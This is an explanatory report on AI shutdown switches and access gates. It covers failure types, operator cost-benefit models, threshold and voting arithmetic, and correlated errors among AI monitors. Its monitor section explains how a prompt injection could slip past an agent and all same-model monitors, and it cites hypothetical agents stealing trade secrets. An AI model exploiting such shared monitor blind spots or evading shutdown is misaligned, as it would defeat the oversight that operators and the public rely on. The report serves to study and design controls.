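# Why operators accept or refuse AI shutdown switches and access gates that may fail

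## Shutdown switches, access gates and the ways they fail

An AI shutdown mechanism is any means of halting an AI system or cutting off its computing power, credentials or network access. Journalists and legislators usually call it a kill switch. An access gate is a check that lets a system work only for authorised users or permitted uses. Both devices limit the harm an AI system can do, but either can fail to act when it should or act when nothing is wrong. An organisation that depends on the system suffers much of the harm from either error, so it may refuse the device, disable it later, or leave it unused in an emergency.

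*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a fictional power company that wants AI to predict breakdowns in its generators. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The software reads sensor data and maintenance records and should warn of a failure 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If it only sends advice to the maintenance team, a stop button causes the company little trouble, because engineers can go back to their old inspection schedule.

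Suppose the company later lets the AI adjust the generator's controls. The agencies urge caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, which is a reason to want an automatic stop. But a bad sensor reading can also trip the stop, leaving a healthy generator without its controller, perhaps on the coldest evening of the year. The company has to decide whether to install the stop, who may trigger it, and what will run the generator afterwards.

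Some operators have already accepted shutdown switches where the stakes are lower. UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, uses AI agents for paperwork, patient flow, billing and scheduling. Awesome Capital (2026), reposting an article from the trade publication Becker's, listed "an immediate kill switch" among the safeguards. The agents have no access to test or drug ordering. Stopping them interrupts office work, so UCHealth's choice is weak evidence of what a hospital would accept for a system that monitors patients.

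### Operators, systems and safe states

The operator is the organisation or person that runs an AI system and depends on its work, such as a power company or a hospital. The developer is the company that built the system. European law uses "deployer" for roughly what this report calls the operator, and "provider" for the developer.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes between AI models, systems and agents. An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on the web. The distinction matters for shutdown because one model may be part of thousands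 of systems. A hospital that disconnects its own system stops only that one, but the developer can stop them all by withdrawing the model.

A safe state is the condition a system is meant to enter when it stops, in which it does the least harm. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that overseers can use to make the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state depends on the system's task. A scheduling agent may simply need to be switched off, but switching off a controller while it is starting a turbine may be one of the worse options.

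### What stopping can mean

Stopping need not mean turning everything off. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should handle incidents with models already in use, contains a taxonomy that runs from blocking one user to destroying the model. Graded measures also appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would oblige large developers to keep a shutdown capability. The main actions are these:

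- Suspending one account: the developer or operator shuts out a user, a group or a suspicious pattern of use, and everyone else carries on.
- Throttling: a cap on computing power, on prompts per hour or on calls to other software slows the system without halting it. In one invented scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, agents running on a company's model are stealing trade secrets, nobody knows who is directing them, and the company brings back an hourly limit on prompts while it investigates.
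- Revoking credentials: an agent needs keys or passwords to reach files and other programs, and without them the model still runs but can no longer act through those accounts. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire on their own, so that an agent cannot go on indefinitely.
- Cutting network access: the system keeps running on its own machine but can no longer send or receive anything.
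- Halting inference: inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs. Halting it prevents new outputs, though a command that the system has already sent to a valve or a bank may still take effect.
- Shutting down everything: the developer withdraws the model from all customers, cuts power to the servers that host it or, at the extreme, deletes it.

A narrow measure spares people unconnected to the fault, but whoever chooses it has to know where the fault lies. *Deployment Corrections* illustrates this with a second scenario, in which attackers are defeating a model's filters and the developer considers keeping service only for customers it trusts. The developer then concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and withdraws the model from everyone.

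### Kinds of access gate

Identity checks are the most familiar gate. A developer can admit only named customers (an allowlist) or keep out known abusers (a blocklist). These checks work best with direct, paying customers. When another company has built an application on the model, the developer may not know who is using it.

Classifiers are programs that screen the text going into or out of a model, rather than the person using it, and block what resembles, say, malware or the genome of a virus. An operator can also add its own checkpoint. Sherlock suggests routing agents through a gateway that inspects their calls to other software and looks for sudden spikes or unusually large data transfers.

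Developers also train models to refuse requests for dangerous outputs. This training doesn't remove the underlying ability, so a cleverly worded request may still bring it out. Contract terms create no technical barrier. A use policy may forbid high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, but the developer has to learn of a breach before it can penalise anyone.

A chip with a built-in licence would run a model only while the licence was valid, so the licence would act as an access gate while in force and as a shutdown switch once it lapsed. The Indian Express (2026) reported that some experts want to build kill switches into GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models, and that the redesign could take years.

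### Four failures

For a switch or gate to work, something has to detect a fault or an improper request, a person or program has to judge it, a command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to carry it out. An error at any step produces one of four failures. The examples in the table are illustrations, and the last two follow scenarios in *Deployment Corrections*.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
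|---|---|---|
| Missed stop | A shutdown mechanism fails to act when it should | A hospital model gets worse so slowly that its automatic suspension never triggers |
| False stop | A shutdown mechanism acts when nothing is wrong | A mistaken alarm cuts off a healthy AI controller at a power station |
| False rejection | An access gate refuses an authorised user or a permitted use | A developer limits prompts during an incident, and an ambulance service missing from the allowlist loses the capacity it needs |
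| False acceptance | An access gate admits an unauthorised user or a forbidden use | An attacker takes over a trusted customer's account and sends forbidden requests from it |

Operators often fail to stop a system because they haven't noticed that it is failing. In *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review), the quality leader, Ms. Lawday, describes models that become less reliable as patients and care practices change. The decline is gradual, without a clear breakdown, and can lead clinicians to overlook a deteriorating patient or order needless tests. Patients and families are also unlikely to raise the alarm. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points out that they have traditionally been early detectors of harm in hospitals, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them.

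An AI system may keep running even after someone has noticed a fault and ordered a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. The backup power that owners install to prevent outages would also keep a system running when authorities tried to shut it down this way.

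False stops do harm beyond the lost output. CISA and its partner agencies warn that alarm errors from AI can cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents, and distract staff, who may then make further mistakes. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that workflows could break down overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable, and that a switch triggered too aggressively could cause economic harm. He was predicting the effects of switches that the law does not yet require, and he cited no actual case.

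The harm from a false stop or false rejection depends heavily on whether the operator can undo it. If the operator cannot undo it in the time available, it is a lockout. Losing access for two hours is a nuisance for a billing office but a lockout for an emergency dispatcher. The usual protection is an override, a procedure that lets an authorised person bypass the gate or cancel the stop, usually leaving a record. An override also adds a risk, because a thief who learns the procedure can use it too.

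### Who holds the switch

Several parties may be able to stop the same system. The operator can disconnect its own installation and revoke its own agents' credentials. The developer can cut off one customer or all of them. A cloud provider, which rents out the machines, can close an account or withdraw computing power, and the operator often exercises its own control through the provider's tools. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent an identity on their cloud platform and to revoke access there if necessary, according to IT Brew.

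A government may have the authority to shut down an AI system but no direct means of doing so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but the company would have to carry it out.

These arrangements look very different to the people running a hospital ward or a control room. The operator knows what a stop will interrupt, while the developer may know less about the patients but more about the danger, for instance because it has seen the same fault at another customer. CISA and its partners want operators to settle part of this in the contract, by specifying when AI features can be switched on or off and giving themselves control. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease software, similarly lets vendors supply documents and updates while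 the hospital stays responsible for local authorisation and oversight. An operator might well accept a switch that it controls but refuse the same switch if the supplier controls it.

### Three forms of unwillingness

An operator can refuse to deploy a switch or gate, or refuse the whole AI system because the protection comes attached to it. The Pentagon's objection to the limits that the developer Anthropic placed on military use of its models was a dispute over a gate of this kind. Refusal can also be the cautious choice when there is no way to carry on after a stop. *From 5G smart hospitals to 6G-enabled learning hospitals* argues that high accuracy or a good return on investment cannot make up for the absence of failover, meaning automatic transfer to a backup. On that view, a hospital should not deploy a high-risk system that lacks failover.

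An operator can also deploy the device and then disable it. Staff may silence an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason, raise its threshold until it rarely triggers, or leave an override permanently on. Because the purchase records still list a working safeguard, this kind of refusal is harder for an outsider to see than an open one.

In the last form, an operator has a working switch and sees signs of a fault, but waits because of everything else that would stop along with the AI. *Deployment Corrections* contains two cases in which a developer acted quickly: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific work, within three days. The concern is that companies will become slower to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. Tay and Galactica cannot confirm that, because neither had been available long enough for other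 businesses to depend on it, but they fit the simpler claim that an AI is easy to stop when little depends on it.

Written criteria can settle part of the decision in advance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found recurring calls for explicit conditions under which a hospital should restrict, suspend or retire a clinical system. The review presents these as themes from the literature, not a validated checklist. Such criteria would help a night-shift doctor who is unsure of her authority, but not a purchasing manager who fears a lockout and wants an override in the contract.

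### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational designs

Since no device is free of faults, designers also choose what a fault will do. In a fail-safe design, a fault puts the system into a safe state. This approach suits machines that are harmless when stopped. Lifts and nuclear reactors both have emergency shutdowns, although a reactor still needs cooling afterwards. UCHealth's scheduling agents are easier to shut down, because a clerk can book the appointments instead.

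A fail-secure design leaves the gate locked after a fault. It makes sense where one forbidden use could do more damage than a long delay, as with a model that can write effective malware or help to design a pathogen. If an emergency department used the same gate on its tool for reading scans, a login server crash would lock staff out of the tool.

Fail-operational designs keep the essential service going after a fault. Power grids and patient monitoring need this because stopping is itself a hazard. CISA and its partner agencies call for mechanisms that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds at which the operator goes back to non-AI systems. They call this "failsafe", but strictly speaking the design is fail-operational, because the service has to continue.

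Continuity of this kind takes more effort than a stop button, because someone has to maintain the old controller and test the handover, and people have to remember how to do the work. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* likewise calls for surgical programmes to be able to keep care safe while their AI is down, and for clinical teams to stay competent to continue without it. If a hospital lets those skills lapse, it still has a fallback on paper, but pressing the switch carries a risk that it did not carry when the hospital installed it.

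One plant can use all three designs. The power company might let its AI controller hand over to a conventional one after a fault, while the gate for remote access to that controller stays locked until an engineer arrives.

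## The trade-off between missed stops and false stops

Most shutdown mechanisms and many access gates depend on a detector, an instrument or program that scores how dangerous the AI system's behaviour looks and triggers a stop when the score passes a set threshold. With any realistic detector, some harmless behaviour scores higher than some dangerous behaviour, so no threshold separates the two. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous behaviour but also interrupts more harmless work.

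*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the right balance of false positives to false negatives as an open question about a national or international off switch for AI. A single operator can calculate much of the answer for its own case.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent's sessions, each a continuous piece of work, and 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor stops 99% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it will almost certainly stop the dangerous one, along with about 100 harmless ones. So only about 1 stop in 100 is justified, even though the monitor is right about 99% of each kind of session.

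The cause is the base rate, the share of sessions that are dangerous. If 1 session in 100 were dangerous, the same monitor would be right in half of its stops. Operators can therefore reduce false stops by monitoring only the riskier sessions, such as those in which the agent can move money or change a machine's settings.

The other remedy is to move the threshold. The table below assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous sessions form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 99% and 1% rates above. The counts are for a million sessions, of which 100 are dangerous.

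| Harmless sessions stopped | Dangerous sessions missed | False stops | Justified stops | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 | 94 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 18% | 100 | 82 | nearly 1 in 2 |

Raising the threshold from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting avoids about 9,000 false stops but lets five more dangerous sessions through, or about 1,800 false stops avoided for each extra miss. Raising it again to the 0.01% setting avoids only about 80 false stops for each extra miss. If an operator thinks a missed dangerous session does 500 times as much harm as a false stop, 0.1% is the best of the three settings.

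The acceptable ratio of false stops to true ones depends on what a stop does. If it pauses a session for a minute while a clerk reads the log, a hundred false stops for each true one may be well worth accepting. If it disconnects a controller from a running generator, a monitor with that ratio is useless as an automatic trigger, though it could still alert an engineer.

A second check can improve both error rates at once, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another, equally good monitor examines every session that the first one flags, and the system stops only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the 100 false stops in 10,000 sessions fall to one, the system still catches 98% of dangerous sessions, and about half of the stops are justified.

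### Voting among several detectors

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades. Two international standards govern much of that work: IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for the process industry. Their main measure for a device that acts only in rare emergencies is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device does not act when the plant needs it (a missed stop). *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes this measure as the device's average unavailability and applies it where demands come no more than once a year.

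False stops, which engineers call spurious trips, get less attention than missed stops. According to Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020), IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest spurious trip rate they will allow but gives no formula for calculating the rate. Ye adds that safety engineers are often preoccupied with the figure for missed stops and unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate. This neglect matters because frequent spurious trips can lead operators to bypass the device.

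Designers can reduce either error by installing several channels, each able to signal a stop, and making them vote. In one-out-of-two voting, one vote is enough to trigger a stop. Ye's example is a pipeline with two shutdown valves, one behind the other. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the emergency stop fails only if both stick open, but the flow stops needlessly if either closes by mistake. With two-out-of-two voting, where both channels must agree, a single faulty channel can block a necessary stop but cannot cause a false one.

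Approximate formulas need four quantities, given here with example values:

- u is the rate at which a channel develops a hidden fault that would prevent it from acting: 0.02 a year.
- s is the rate at which a channel calls for a stop without cause: 0.1 a year.
- T is the time between the tests that reveal hidden faults: 1 year.
- R is the time needed to repair a channel after a false call: 0.01 year, or between three and four days.

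With one channel, a hidden fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the year, so on average it goes undetected for half a year. The chance that the channel is faulty at a random moment is uT/2, or 1%. One-out-of-two voting fails only if both channels are faulty at once. The chance of that is (ut)² at time t after the last test, and it averages (uT)²/3 over the interval. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two channels are faulty, and since three channels make three pairs, the chance is three times as high.

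False stops follow the same logic. Under two-out-of-two voting, a false stop requires one channel to make a false call, which happens at a combined rate of 2s, and the other to make one before staff have repaired the first, which has probability sR. With three channels, the first false call comes at a rate of 3s, and either of the other two channels can make the second.

| Voting | Probability of a missed stop | Example | False stops a year | Example |
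|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | uT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 |
| One out of two | (uT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 |
| Two out of two | uT | 0.02 | 2s²R | 0.0002 |
| Two out of three | (uT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 0.0006 |

Compared with a single channel, one-out-of-two voting makes missed stops 75 times rarer but doubles false stops. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false stops but doubles missed stops. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, making missed stops 25 times rarer and false stops about 170 times rarer. That explains its appeal to an operator who fears both errors, though it requires buying and maintaining a third channel.

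PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refining, printed a comparison with the same four missed-stop results and warned readers not to use such equations, which leave out a good deal, for real calculations. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training guide from an industry group, works through a fuller example of a pressure shutdown with three sensors voting two out of three, duplicated electronics and two valves. The first calculation gives one missed stop in 777 demands. Allowing for the greater effect of shared faults among three sensors raises the rate to one in 717. Adding the effect of yearly tests that do not reveal every fault, including valve tests that find only 85% of faults, raises it to one in 295.

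In the first of those calculations, the valves account for about four-fifths of the missed stops, so more sensors could not have helped much. The same is likely true of an AI system with three careful monitors and a single command that cuts its network access, since that command can fail too. Barnett and Scher ask whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data centre.

### When the detectors share a fault

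The results in the voting table assume that the channels fail independently. Three sensors from the same faulty batch do not fail independently, nor do three valves that the same technician fitted wrongly. Safety engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause and disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) says the beta factor is still the default model of shared-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508.

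Shared causes add a term to each formula. In Ye's versions, the probability of a missed stop under two-out-of-three voting becomes

((1 − β)uT)² + βuT/2

and the yearly rate of false stops becomes

6((1 − β)s)²R + βs.

The first part of each sum is small because it requires two separate failures, while the second requires only one shared cause. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes the one-out-of-two formula in terms of a single channel's failure probability P, as roughly 4P²/3 + βP. If P is 1%, shared causes contribute more than separate failures once β passes about 1.3%.

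The next table applies the example values to two-out-of-three voting. The last two values of β come from research on AI reviewers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability of a missed stop | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.0013 | 0.0105 |
| 46% | 0.0047 | 0.046 |
| 90% | 0.0090 | 0.090 |
| One channel, for comparison | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If all three channels share 10% of their errors, false stops are 17 times as common as the formula for independent channels predicts. The 61508 Association uses 10% for its sensors and valves before any adjustment. At 46%, three channels cut errors by slightly more than half compared with one. At 90%, an operator who pays for three channels gets about the same error rate as with one.

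A shutdown system built from several AI monitors may well fall at the bad end of this range. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. A prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that an agent reads, may work on the agent and on every monitor built on the same model, so that no monitor triggers a stop. An unusual but legitimate request may cause all of them to trigger one, and voting will not prevent that false stop.

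Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, applied the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their model, a fault escapes k reviewers with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, where γ is the chance that a shared weakness makes all of them miss it and q is the chance that a reviewer misses it independently. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change γ. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two fully independent ones would both miss 1%. If a shared weakness hides more than 1% of faults, adding one independent reviewer therefore catches more faults than adding any number of copies of the first.

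Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than measured, the 90% in the table for reviewers from the same model family. They derived the 46% from an experiment with models from different companies, reported in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

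Kohli converted the overlap into a number of effective votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges could not exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing.

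Ghanem and Al-Bander call their use of this result indicative, because Kohli's models were not auditing anything, and they treat the shared weakness they calculated from it as an upper limit. Even so, that limit is far higher than in ordinary engineering, where they report an expected beta factor of roughly 0.5% to 5% under IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

Other measurements also show that changing the supplier helps less than a buyer might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel beat every individual judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice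 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but an operator cannot count on the remaining mistakes becoming more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share weaknesses, because a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction.

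These studies used language puzzles, product labels, quizzes and forecasts, so the beta factor for AI shutdown monitors could be higher or lower than 46%. An operator can measure it by giving its monitors the same test cases and counting how often they fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that a simple majority of AI validators is not enough when their errors coincide, and proposes selecting validators based on such measurements.

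A different kind of check, such as a mechanical overspeed trip or a fixed temperature limit on a generator, is likely to add more protection than another model. But even checks built separately can fail together. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. A fixed rule also shares a fault with the AI monitors if it reads the same broken sensor.

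### The operator's sum

Whether an operator should accept a given device is a separate question from how well the device works. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a machine's incentive to let a human switch it off, but the operator has incentives too. The rule below is this reference's own simple model of them. An operator who weighs only expected costs accepts a shutdown mechanism if

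d(1 − m)H > fC + K

The left side is the harm to the operator that the device prevents in an average year, where d is the number of dangerous events a year, m is the share of them that the device misses, and H is the harm to the operator from each event. The right side is the yearly cost of the device, where f is the number of false stops a year, C is the cost of each, and K is upkeep. The rule assumes that a successful stop prevents all the harm, which tends to overstate the device's benefit.

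Suppose the power company from the first section expects its AI controller to cause one dangerous event in a hundred years, so d is 0.01. The stop would miss one such event in ten, so m is 0.1. An event would cost the company $50 million in damaged equipment and lost sales. The stop trips falsely twice a year at $400,000 a time, and its upkeep costs $100,000.

The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $450,000 a year. The expected cost is 2 × $400,000 + $100,000, or $900,000. The company refuses, which is the right decision by its own accounting.

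The company would still refuse the switch if the detector never missed a dangerous event, because the benefit would rise only to $500,000. It would accept if false stops fell to one every two years, which would reduce the yearly cost to $300,000. The break-even point is 0.875 false stops a year. The company could also accept two a year if it restarted the generator quickly enough to bring the cost of each below $175,000. A supplier that wants customers to install its switch may therefore gain more by speeding up restarts than by improving detection.

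Voting is one way to reduce f, but the beta factor can determine whether it reduces f enough for the company to accept. Suppose the company replaces its single monitor with three, at least two of which must agree to trigger a stop, and each makes two false calls a year. If 10% of their false calls have a shared cause, the formula gives about 0.4 false stops a year, and the company accepts as long as the extra monitors add less than about $190,000 to the upkeep. If the share is 46%, the company still has about one false stop a year and refuses even if the extra monitors are free.

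The company's estimate of d matters as much, and it is the hardest number to check. If the dangerous event came once in 50 years instead of once in 100, the benefit would double to $900,000 and equal the cost of the original device. The company would learn very little about which figure is right from ten years without the event. But its records would show a false stop every six months and what each one cost. An operator who learns mainly from experience will therefore tend to know f and C well and to guess at d.

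The simple rule also ignores attitudes to risk. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt a firm, it may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. The possibility of bankruptcy can also make a firm less willing to pay for protection, because it cannot lose more than it has, and others bear any harm beyond that.

### Harm that falls on other people

A failure at a power station can black out homes, shops and hospitals that have no say in how the company runs its controller. Suppose the dangerous event would cause $1 billion of harm in total, of which the company bears only $50 million. For society as a whole, the device prevents an expected $9 million of harm a year, against the same $900,000 in costs, so a public authority would want it even though the company is sensible to refuse it.

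| Case | Harm prevented a year | Cost a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, two false stops a year | $450,000 | $900,000 | Refuse |
| Society, two false stops a year | $9,000,000 | $900,000 | Accept |
| Operator, one false stop in two years | $450,000 | $300,000 | Accept |

This gap can arise even when the company is careful and well informed. Both sides can agree on every probability and still reach opposite decisions because they count different losses. Changing who pays can settle such a dispute, but more information about the danger will not. If the law made the company liable for a little over $100 million per event, or if someone else covered slightly more than $450,000 a year of its costs, its own calculation would favour the stop.

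False stops can also hurt outsiders, and a public authority has to count that harm. If each false stop also caused a blackout, the full cost might be far more than the company's $400,000. In this example, society should refuse the device if a false stop costs more than about $4.45 million in total. A hospital that objects on its patients' behalf to an automatic stop may be making this argument, and the size of the danger is not enough by itself to refute it.

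### Why average reliability misleads

So far we have assumed that every false stop does the same harm. That is often badly wrong for an access gate, because the harm from a false rejection depends on what the user was trying to do. For example, a gate might handle 10,000 routine uses and 10 emergency uses a year.

| Kind of use | Uses a year | False rejection rate | Expected false rejections | Cost of each | Expected cost a year |
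|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Emergency | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The gate wrongly rejects about 0.1% of all uses, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% reliable. Yet emergencies, which are one use in a thousand, account for 99.9% of the expected cost. An operator who applied the average rate and the usual $100 per false rejection to all 10,010 uses would estimate the cost at about $1,000 a year instead of $1,001,000. If the expected benefit were $450,000, as in the power company's case, that mistake would lead the operator to accept a gate it would otherwise refuse.

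An update can lower the average rate of false rejections and still make the gate worse. Suppose it halves the rate in routine use but doubles it in emergencies, to 10%. The overall rate falls from about 0.10% to 0.06%, but the expected cost rises to about $2 million. To guard against this, the operator should replace fC in its sum with a separate product for each kind of use.

A gate is likely to do worse in an emergency. People log in from unfamiliar places, cover for absent colleagues and make requests unlike the ordinary ones a classifier was trained on. The event that creates the need for access may also cut off the login server. Missed stops have a milder version of this problem, which the standard formula obscures by averaging over the year. With one channel and the example values above, the probability of a missed stop is close to zero just after the yearly test and about 2% just before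 the next.

Operators cannot quickly learn the rejection rate in emergencies from ordinary records. With ten emergency uses a year and a 5% rejection rate, there is a 60% chance that a year passes without a rejection. An operator who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one would need 59 emergency uses, or nearly six years of records. Realistic drills can supply that number much sooner, provided they reproduce the bad connections, borrowed accounts and odd requests of a real emergency.

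## Locks on guns, nuclear weapons and cockpit doors

Police officers, nuclear commanders and airlines had to decide whether to trust locks that might fail them in an emergency long before anyone proposed access gates for AI. American police have been wary of guns that fire only for an authorised user. The US armed forces opposed locks on their nuclear weapons, then took about fifteen years to fit them. Airlines installed stronger cockpit doors, and in 2015 one kept a captain out while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain.

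### Guns that recognise their users

A smart gun checks who is holding it and then frees or blocks the firing mechanism. Some designs detect a token that the user wears. *Smart Gun Technology* (Hayes, 2016) describes the iGun M-2000, a shotgun that works with a ring. Gripping the gun presses a lever in the stock, which makes the gun send a radio signal. A chip in the ring draws power from that signal and sends back a code. If the code matches, the gun repeats the check and can fire only after a second match. A token works through gloves, but a thief who takes both the token and the gun can shoot.

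Other designs measure the user's body, so the user doesn't have to carry a separate key. A fingerprint reader on the grip compares the print with those of registered users. A prototype pistol from the New Jersey Institute of Technology has 32 sensors that record how the hand squeezes the grip as the finger pulls the trigger. But no two readings of the same hand are identical, so the designer has to set a threshold for a match and, as with any detector, trade false rejections against false acceptances.

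The fullest engineering study is the National Academy of Engineering's *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns*, from 2005. Its committee gave highest priority to reliability, what the gun does when the lock breaks, and how well the lock recognises people. It drew on a Sandia National Laboratories survey that identified more than 70 requirements from interviews with police officers.

| Question | Police handgun | Home handgun |
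|---|---|---|
| What happens if the lock breaks or loses power? | The gun can still fire | The owner chooses; locked if children live there |
| How often may it reject an authorised user? | As close to never as possible | The same |
| How often may it accept a stranger? | At most 5% of attempts | The same |
| How fast must it recognise the user? | 0.25 seconds or less | The same |
| Must it work with gloves? | Yes | No |

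These limits are deliberately unequal. A lock that accepts a stranger once in 20 attempts would be a poor barrier to a thief with time to spare. If his attempts were independent, he would have an even chance of opening it after about 14. But it might stop an attacker who has one second in a struggle, or a child who pulls the trigger once. The committee tolerated this false acceptance rate because lowering it usually means more false rejections.

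A police gun with a dead battery should work like an ordinary gun, because a gun that will not fire endangers an officer under attack. A parent may want a fail-secure gun, which stays locked when the battery dies. A manufacturer that ships only one of these designs will therefore not meet both buyers' needs.

### What police and buyers objected to

The main argument for police smart guns is that they would stop attackers from firing a weapon seized from an officer. The FBI counted 616 American police officers killed in the line of duty from 1994 to 2003, 50 of them with their own weapons. That is about five a year, down from around 15 a year in the 1980s. The National Academy of Engineering credits the fall partly to holsters that resist grabbing, body armour, better trauma care and training. Most of these measures cannot stop an officer from firing, and they had already removed much of the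 harm that a lock was meant to prevent.

Even a low failure rate can cancel a lock's benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose American officers face 1,000 moments a year in which they must fire at once, and would die in half of them if the gun didn't fire. A lock that wrongly blocked 1% of those attempts would kill five officers a year, as many as a perfect lock could save from being shot with their own guns. If it blocked only 0.1%, it would save ten times as many officers as it killed. Officers who doubt that a new device can achieve the lower rate have good reason to refuse it, even if they worry about gun-grabs.

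POLICE Magazine's *A Really Dumb Idea*, an opinion piece against the Obama administration's smart-gun programme, lists ways the lock might fail in a fight. The ring or watch that unlocks the gun can break, or a bullet can knock it off. Sweat, blood or dirt can cover a fingerprint sensor. Even a working sensor takes a fraction of a second, and the writer compares it with his phone, which fails to read his finger about half the time. He offers no measurements, and a phone is a weak guide to how a purpose-built gun would perform. Still, his complaints closely resemble the requirements Sandia collected from officers, and he expects there will eventually be a usable smart gun.

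The article also claims that smart guns may do little to prevent gun-grabs, but it offers almost no evidence for this. A token lock could still let an attacker fire, however. Hayes says that a token should work from a few inches away at most, and in a struggle the officer's ring may well be that close to a gun in the attacker's hand. A biometric lock avoids this problem, but if an officer falls, her partner can use her gun only if somebody has registered him beforehand.

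Manufacturers had their own reasons to hesitate. NSSF, the American firearms industry's trade association, says a maker could be sued if a dead battery left a gun locked and its owner died unable to fire it, or left it unlocked and a child fired it. It adds that a successful smart gun might prompt lawsuits claiming that all the company's ordinary guns were defective because they lacked the feature. It also fears that owners would rely on the lock and leave loaded guns lying about. NSSF is an interested party, but the National Academy of Engineering also thought that liability might have to be settled before anyone could sell such guns.

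An NSSF fact sheet cites a poll in which 74% of Americans thought smart-gun technology would not be reliable for protection and over 80% said they were unlikely to buy it. The fact sheet gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions, and the respondents were Americans in general, not people shopping for a gun. The poll is reasonable evidence that distrust is common, but it cannot show how many people would buy a smart gun with a published record of reliability, because respondents had no such record to consult.

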